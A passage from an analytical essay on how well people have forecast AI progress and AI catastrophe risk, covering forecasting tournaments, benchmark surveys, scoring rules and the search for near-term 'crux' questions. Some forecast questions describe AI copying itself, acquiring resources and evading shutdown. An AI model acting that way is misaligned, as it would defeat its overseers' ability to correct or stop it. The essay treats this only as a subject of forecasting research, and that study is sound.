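If the same people do well again and still hold no distinctive view of the risks, the first explanation will look best. If the rankings change almost at random, it will look more likely that the forecasters differ little in skill, though noisy scores could produce the same result. The institute could then score a more varied group on the same questions.

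Even a clear correlation in 2030 between accuracy and worry about AI would need careful interpretation, because much may depend on a few questions about AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Since the experts were also more worried about AI, a yes would help to produce the correlation. It would show that they were right about the speed of progress, which is only part of the argument about danger.

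### From fast progress to catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines several claims. In the tournament, the worried participants expected rapid progress, doubted that developers could align AI with human values, and thought people would keep using more powerful systems anyway. The less worried participants expected progress to slow, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought regulation or collective action would keep people from using dangerous systems. The table lists these claims separately and adds the final one needed for a catastrophe.

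| Step | Resolved questions that test it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable | AI benchmarks, the mathematical olympiad and other measures of progress |
| People give it control over important things | None |
| It acts against people's interests, or someone misuses it | None |
| Regulation and other defences fail | None |
| The harm kills a tenth of humanity, or everyone | None |

The two groups disagreed least about the step that the questions test. The AI experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed much more about the economic effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

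The organisers asked about this more directly in a survey after the tournament. When participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the respondents' medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. Agreeing that AGI will arrive by 2070 would therefore reduce the ratio between the groups from about nine to six but widen the gap in percentage points, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives.

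Karger and his colleagues also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups' median forecasts hardly differed on the short-run questions. This alone could explain much of the lack of correlation, since questions on which the two sides agree can't show which side is right about extinction.

A dissenter's record of forecasting benchmark results accurately should raise trust in that person's forecasts of AI capability, but should have only a limited effect on trust in their other forecasts about AI risk. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extremely capable AI this century at 50% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4%. If new results convince the sceptic that such AI is certain, the second figure rises to 0.8%, as long as nothing else changes. It won't rise to 10% unless the sceptic also changes their mind about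 alignment, regulation or people's ability to survive.

### Why extinction forecasts escape ordinary scoring

Since nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, every score that anyone receives on such a question will be for an outcome of "no". For a forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q, the only part of the expected Brier score that anyone can ever collect is the part for survival:

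(1 − p)q²

Forecasters can be scored on extinction only if it doesn't happen, so their expected penalty is smallest when they give it a probability of zero, whatever they believe. A scoring rule that rewards honesty on ordinary questions therefore rewards everyone for saying that extinction is impossible.

Sempere describes a milder version of the problem. If AI makes everyone extremely rich, a prize for predicting it will be worth little, so forecasters who care about the prize have an incentive to say it won't happen. Forecasters may also look like alarmists if their high forecasts lead governments to reduce the risk. Asking them to estimate the risk if nobody acts would avoid this, but that question could never be resolved once somebody acted.

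Survival does provide some evidence, since every quiet year is slightly more likely if the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance over a century and another gives it 10%. Both think the hazard, meaning the chance of extinction in any year that humanity reaches, is the same throughout. Their chances of surviving the first decade are

0.99^0.1 = 0.9990 and 0.90^0.1 = 0.9895

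The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two numbers, and it measures how much the odds should move towards the less worried forecaster. Here it is about 1.01. A listener who started out thinking both forecasters equally likely to be right would end the decade giving the less worried one a 50.2% chance. Surviving the entire century gives a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which would raise that chance from 50% to 52.4%.

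Few people who worry about AI think the hazard is even, because they expect it to grow as AI becomes more capable. If both forecasters spread the risk over the century in the same way, the factor for the first decade is

(0.99/0.90)^w

where w is the share of the century's total hazard that falls in that decade.

| How the hazard is spread | w | Bayes factor for a quiet first decade | Listener's view moves from 50% to |
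|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.10 | 1.0096 | 50.24% |
| Rising steadily from zero | 0.01 | 1.001 | 50.02% |
| Entirely after the first decade | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Years without catastrophe are stronger evidence against a forecaster who is nearly certain of extinction than against one who is less certain. A 99% chance of extinction over the century, with the same risk each year, implies a 63% chance of surviving the first decade. If humanity survives it, the odds shift by a factor of about 1.6 in favour of a forecaster who put the century's risk at 1%. But if both forecasters think the annual risk rises steadily from zero, the factor is only 1.05. Anyone who gives a high figure for the century should therefore say in advance how much of the risk falls in the next few years, because a decade without catastrophe can't test a forecast whose timing is specified only afterwards.

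Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. In the tournament, the median probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters. If this happens, the result will favour the experts by six to one. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to one, and nobody will know until the end of the century.

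It is also unclear what people mean when they state very small probabilities. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. They then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number shown, so the second answer isn't necessarily better. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway, but the organisers hadn't tried this on them when Karger described the result. Scorers can check how well someone handles small probabilities by asking about known risks, such as death by lightning. This would catch people who confuse 1% with one in a million, but it wouldn't test what they know about AI.

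### Criticisms of the tournament

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a project would be unusually open to strange ideas. Karger accepts that it was a convenience sample and would recruit differently next time. But he points out that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys, and that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part.

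Selection may have affected the superforecasters too. Three declined Karger's invitation because they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting, so the group may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. But Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members knew more about the technology and had spent longer on the question. If so, what good forecasters think about AI depends heavily on which ones are asked.

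The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI outcomes in the 2025 results, so critics can argue that they didn't know enough about AI. But technical knowledge helps most with the first step, predicting how capable AI will become. An AI researcher has no obvious advantage in judging whether governments will regulate in time or whether people could survive an attack. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so neither group's figures should be treated as its current view.

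Some participants complained that others made little effort. One recalled that one forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that feedback usually arrived more than a week later, from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Karger read the discussions as they happened and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent, while others were like ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He thinks the organisers asked too many questions and gave the debates too little structure, but he says the participants still engaged more than people had in any earlier study of these risks. More effort might not have produced agreement, because when the Forecasting Research Institute later had 22 people argue only about AI, they hardly converged either.

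The incentives are harder to defend. The bonuses for accuracy covered only questions due by 2030, so nobody was paid for whether their own estimate of extinction was right. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. They added reciprocal scoring for this reason, but it rewards people for knowing what other forecasters believe, and those forecasters may all be wrong.

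## Who forecast AI progress best from 2024 to 2026

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Since then, larger groups who knew what language models could do have forecast AI progress a year or more ahead. For many of their forecasts, the outcome is now known or progress has already exceeded the prediction.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 on what AI would be like at the end of 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Lifland and Kokotajlo later used the respondents' answers as a rough consensus when grading "AI 2027". Most respondents came through X or the website's newsletter, and they were more alarmed than most experts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, half of them expected machines to do every task better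 and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
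| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median respondent did well on the benchmarks, but the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The overall forecast of 40% combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3 had already beaten the median forecast from before the announcement. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points too low and the median after the announcement about 10 points too high.

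Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as much as there was.

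Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at forecasting benchmark results than people who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The people with early dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, which made them more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect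 rapid progress on benchmarks and still put human-level AI decades away, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. On that view, a year of benchmark results is weak evidence about whose date is right.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP started in June 2025 and will run for three years. It has over 300 experts (computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In its first three surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly gave similar forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on about 70% of questions.

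Most of LEAP's questions have later deadlines, but AI has already passed several of the median forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Such a small set makes the score a rough measure of ability, but the experts were forecasting the score, and their median for 2026 amounted to about two problems.

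In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

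The experts' median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, although FutureSearch put the recent pace at about four months. Extending the four-month pace would have given a forecast of about six and a half hours. As in the 2022 tournament, many forecasters would have done better by extending the current trend.

On some questions, superforecasters have since come to expect as much AI progress as the experts do, or more. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The institute also repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

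### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The groups were not answering the same questions, and only some made formal forecasts.

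| Forecaster | Kind of forecast | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | Formal, with numbers and dates | Too slow on benchmarks and revenue |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Formal survey | Far too slow on mathematics |
| Todd, March 2025 | Informal figures in an article | About three on track, three or four too slow |
| Todd, from August 2025 | Formal, with ranges | Three within range, two much too slow |
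| "AI 2027" | Scenario of a likely path | Events moved at 70–90% of its pace |
| Company leaders | Public remarks | Slightly too fast |

Todd's largest miss on a benchmark was FrontierMath. Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, higher than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026 when most of the panel forecast about three.

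The favourable verdict on company leaders is the least secure. Todd's rule is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if it referred only to Anthropic. But Todd didn't score a complete list of such forecasts, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists four of its five settled predictions as misses. One was Elon Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025. Marcus points out that Musk made a similar prediction in August 2026 for the end of 2027. Todd's rule makes it hard for any leader to do badly, because it allows up to three times the stated period. Under that rule, Musk's first prediction would not fail until 2029.

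No forecaster was best overall. The AI Digest's respondents have the best record on benchmarks, but only for 2025. "AI 2027" did better on revenue, but its forecast was still too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

### Mathematics

AI progress exceeded forecasts most in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium problems was about 2054, according to Todd. A previous survey had put this 27 years away (VentureBeat), so researchers had not become more optimistic.

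Forecasters' estimates rose slowly over the next two years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The forecasts in the table have different deadlines, so the last column converts each to a yearly chance. This assumes the chance is the same every year, though most people probably expected it to rise.

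| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 20% by 2030 | 4% |
| Second half of 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, under strict rules | 26.5% before 2030 | 8% |
| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

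If OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result from autumn 2026 counts as a yes, a 5% forecast for 2026 has a Brier score of 0.90.

Low forecasts had seemed reasonable not long before. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released a test of ten small research problems, and no language model came close to solving them all. Scientific American concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". But an earlier Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, had a deadline of July 2025, so the 73 forecasters who had given a 1% chance were right to be sceptical.

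### Whether Eric Schmidt's forecast shows skill

Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough in mathematics. In July 2025, Schmidt said on the podcast Moonshots (2025) that it was likely that world-class mathematicians would "emerge in the next one year that are AI based". Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". It was less specific than a prediction about a Millennium problem, since Schmidt didn't give a probability, name a problem or say how anyone could tell whether an AI was world-class.

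His forecast was also slightly early on a strict reading. Moonshots recorded the conversation on 5 June 2025 and published it in mid-July, so his one-year window ended in June or July 2026. On 21 July, Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that Alpöge had used Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1939. The Navier-Stokes result came seven weeks later. A grader could call the forecast a near miss or undecidable, but his date was far closer than 2054.

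Schmidt's other forecasts make this one look less like skill. In April 2025 he predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year (Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*), which didn't happen. In December he said that "many people" expected AI mathematicians "in the next year", according to The Harvard Crimson (2025), which moved the deadline back by six months. Someone who keeps renewing a one-year forecast will be right whenever the event happens.

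In Paris that July, Schmidt described a "San Francisco Consensus" among people who expected AI to change the whole world within two to six years, but added that their agreement didn't make it true (Sadki, 2025, *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*). Hassabis had made a more specific remark in January, about a Millennium problem. LEAP panellists who gave high chances of a solution often cited his remark, while those who gave low chances tended to ignore or dismiss it. Those who took Hassabis seriously did better here, but they were trusting someone with inside information and needed no special insight into mathematics.

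The best evidence of Schmidt's skill is that he gave a reason to expect mathematics to change before other fields, which general enthusiasm for AI would not provide. He said that mathematics and programming use limited languages and need no outside data, so AI could keep improving at them with more electricity. He expected breakthroughs in biology to come later. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes effort fits this reasoning well because it ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

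Marcus now makes a related point to argue for caution. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) says OpenAI's October results might be a step towards AGI, or might rely on computers being able to check proofs and so show nothing about other fields. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that a talented mathematician guided the AI for months. If "pure fantasy" meant that the forecast had almost no chance of coming true, Marcus was badly wrong about mathematics. But he could still be right about how far the methods will generalise, and only progress in fields where answers are hard to check can settle that.

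Sceptics can avoid losing such arguments by changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that some people now deny they ever doubted it. His account relies on memory rather than a record from the time. The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage wrote down for 2027 are a better test, because neither side can quietly change them.

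### Telling a lean from understanding

The outcomes of most of these questions depend on the overall pace of AI progress. Epoch AI says that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores correlate well with scores on the survey's other benchmarks, perhaps because all of them reflect the same underlying capability. Better models also bring in more revenue and prove more theorems. The survey therefore amounts to only a few independent questions, and a forecaster with no special knowledge can outscore others by being optimistic in a fast period or pessimistic in a slow one.

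A simple model shows roughly how often this happens. Suppose the gap between the outcome and the consensus averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 on every question. One forecaster always predicts 0.5 above the consensus and has no other information. This optimist will have a lower squared error than the consensus whenever the outcomes average more than 0.25 above it. The table gives the chance of that both when the questions are independent and when half the variance comes from the pace of AI progress, which affects every question.

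| Questions | Independent | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36% |

A hundred independent questions will expose the optimist almost every time, but if the questions share a cause, asking a hundred instead of ten makes almost no difference. A pessimist who always forecasts 0.5 below the consensus is as likely to beat it as the optimist is, so one of the two will beat the consensus in nearly three periods out of four.

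The way to catch a fixed lean is to use questions that should come apart. Let d be the distance of a forecast above the consensus, and x the distance of the outcome above it. The average improvement in squared error then splits into two parts:

lean = 2 × mean(d) × mean(x) − mean(d)²

understanding = 2 × cov(d, x) − var(d)

The lean part rewards forecasting above the consensus when outcomes were generally higher than the consensus. The understanding part rewards knowing which outcomes would be high or low relative to the others, so someone who always forecasts above the consensus by the same amount gets exactly zero for that part.

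Revenue and public concern in the AI Digest survey are a good example because someone who exaggerates the importance of AI would overestimate both. The three forecasters in the table are invented. The table uses the survey's medians as the consensus and measures distances in doublings, so a forecast of twice the median has d = 1. Actual revenue was 0.93 doublings above its median, and actual public concern was 1.68 doublings below.

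| Forecaster | Revenue | Public concern | Lean | Understanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles both medians | $32 billion | 4% | −1.75 | 0 | −1.75 |
| Halves both medians | $8 billion | 1% | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Doubles revenue, halves concern | $32 billion | 1% | 0 | +1.60 | +1.60 |

The optimist who doubled every forecast would have been almost exactly right about revenue, and might have become known for it. But the forecast for public concern would have lowered that person's overall score by much more than the revenue forecast raised it. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, so the same calculation would have to be done on a longer list of questions.

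Todd expected rapid progress in AI but wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while". That has held up so far, as has Kokotajlo's similar forecast about growth, whereas Schmidt's forecast about programmers was wrong. Most forecasters expected little effect on jobs, so Todd did no better than the consensus on that question, but his forecast does show that he wasn't simply predicting big changes in every area.

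A forecaster can also understand AI's capabilities without understanding its effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that most of the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 story were right, but most of the political and cultural ones were wrong. "AI 2027" shows a similar pattern, since it wrongly had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo thinks such forecasters did well by extending straight lines on graphs even when the results sounded like science fiction. This is a real skill, and many experts on the LEAP panel would have forecast better with it. But no graph of AI's abilities can show whether the United States and China will negotiate, and Nardo expects such questions to become more important.

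### An anomaly or normal error

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". He says the best human forecasters and the AI systems that now match them have underestimated AI progress every year. In his view, forecasting techniques that work well on other subjects fail on AI.

Todd's more ordinary explanation is that two mistakes made the forecasts too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one because it was unclear which would last. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so each equal step adds more percentage points than the last. Todd reports doing better after correcting both mistakes in late 2025.

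Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem, and some evidence supports them. The AI Digest let respondents give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across seven questions, about 77% of these ranges did, though only 58% did for revenue. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from individual experts' own uncertainty, so an outcome far from the median may still be within many experts' ranges. The researchers' date of 2054 is also less damning than it sounds, because at a constant yearly chance it implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. Many of the misses share one cause, so they may amount to a single surprise.

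The direction of the errors is harder to attribute to chance. Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and the LEAP medians were too low again in late 2025 and spring 2026. If each round had independently been equally likely to err either way, all three would have been too low only one time in eight. This is weak evidence, because the rounds overlapped and many of the same trends drove their results.

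FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison. By January 2025, the AI Digest's respondents had a median forecast of a 40% score by the end of that year, and they were right. In the second half of the year, most LEAP panellists expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026. They had more recent information and a later deadline, yet they did worse than the AI Digest's respondents, who were volunteers from a newsletter. AI progress was therefore possible to forecast, at least on this benchmark. The volunteers may still have done better partly because they tended to expect fast progress and the year happened to be fast. Their forecasts for a slow year would be the best test of that.

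## Choosing questions, bets and baselines that test dissenters early

Years of accurate forecasts about AI benchmarks may not show who is right about catastrophe, because worried people and sceptics often expect similar results. Testing the two sides before the end of the century requires near-term events that they predict differently and that both accept as evidence about the danger, and such events are harder to find than most people assume.

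### What makes an early question useful

A question is a good test if the two sides give it different probabilities, so that the answer favours one of them, and if the answer would also change somebody's long-term estimate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, put a number on the second condition. Suppose a person gives AI catastrophe a probability p and gives the near-term question a chance c of resolving as yes. After a yes the person would revise p to a, and after a no to b. The expected information from the question is

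c × D(a, p) + (1 − c) × D(b, p)

where D(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

D is larger the further the answer moves the estimate. The total is how much the person expects their log score on the catastrophe question to improve once they know the answer. Dividing the total by the value of a perfect question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, makes it easier to interpret. That value is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

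In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The two values of D are 0.0184 and 0.0061, so the expected information is 0.0104. A perfect question would give her 0.50, so this one gives about 2% of the maximum. That was typical of the best questions that worried people found.

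The question of whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 has no value here, even though many people expect powerful AI to speed up growth. It meets the first condition, since the median worried participant in the researchers' study gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 10%. But the worried participant's risk estimate was 25% whether the answer was yes or no, and the sceptic's was 0.1%, so D is zero in every case. Many participants pointed out that the US had grown that fast before, or saw no clear link between growth and danger.

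A question can also matter to the debate without showing which side is better at forecasting. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about AI alignment would agree on a solution in principle. A yes would have cut the worried group's median risk estimate to 2%, but it would have counted equally against both groups' forecasts.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

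These figures come from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the two sides closer to agreement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

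Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. In this project, a crux was a near-term question whose answer they expected to most change one or both sides' estimates of the risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each.

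The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the public and political reaction to AI that spring. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

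The table gives median answers to some of the questions, all with deadlines around 2030. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other.

| Question | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk after yes / no | Sceptics' risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
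| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question about self-copying was the best crux for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. At those medians, a yes answer would favour the concerned group's forecasts by 25 to one, and a no answer would favour the sceptics' by 1.3 to one. It was also the question most likely to narrow the gap in 49 of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned person. The question about alignment researchers was more likely to push the two sides further apart.

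Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the question resolved yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it resolved no, Yael would go down to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19. Blake gave yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combine into 22%. With that weighting, the expected gap is 21.7 points, about one point narrower than before. On the researchers' own measure, based on log scores, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

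The best crux was likely to close about a twentieth of the gap by 2030, mostly because worried people would become less worried if nothing happened. Several cruxes together might close more, but the organisers didn't ask how people would react to combinations of them. With only eleven people in each group, most of the sceptics' ranking of questions was noise.

Low estimates also limit how much anyone can expect to learn. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. The sceptics named events that would alarm them, such as two AI disasters with rising death tolls, but they thought these so unlikely that questions about them offered little expected information.

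In the mathematics row, the sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel problems than the concerned group did, and neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much. People who foresaw the 2026 proofs deserve credit, but by these participants' own estimates the proofs are weak evidence about catastrophe.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. Such questions can't independently test a dissenter, though it is reasonable to learn from people whose judgment one respects.

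### Better questions from interviews

The institute also tried to get better questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely by a nearer date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewer then asked them to suppose the event had happened and name another for a later date, and so on. The answers form a tree whose branches show how the estimate changes with each answer.

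The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the researchers used these ratings, along with others meant to represent the experts' views, to shortlist questions for slower forecasts. They then compared questions from the interviews with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = 0.025).

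| Question | Share of maximum information, superforecasters' average |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of things such as bank accounts, voting or travel | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Ray Kurzweil's public bet with Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test | 0.3% |

The size of the advantage is uncertain, because one person's strong opinion can dominate an average of eight people. The same eight also helped choose the shortlist, which favours the interview questions. The one-minute screening was unreliable too, since it rejected the question that later topped the table, and the researchers had to restore it. Still, the popular questions were mostly about how capable AI would become, and the superforecasters learned more from questions about actual harm. A dissenter who wants to be tested on danger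 can start with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which takes public forecasts on four of the most informative questions and on the chance of extinction given each answer.

A smaller study shows the limits of a good crux. In 2025 METR and the institute surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about what would happen if AI took over AI research. They asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured the advance in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

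When they assumed that AI would outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. They would have learned little from high scores on RE-Bench, which consists of day-long research tasks, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. The survey listed four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold didn't close the gap. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 18 respondents, but in the 2022 tournament, too, most of the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

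### Building a record in pairs

Individuals can start a forecasting record without waiting for a tournament. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published forecasts in five fields. In each field, the blogger gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. The blogger scored the forecasts in August, with a lot of help from two AI models.

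| Field | 80% task | By 13 August | 20% task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
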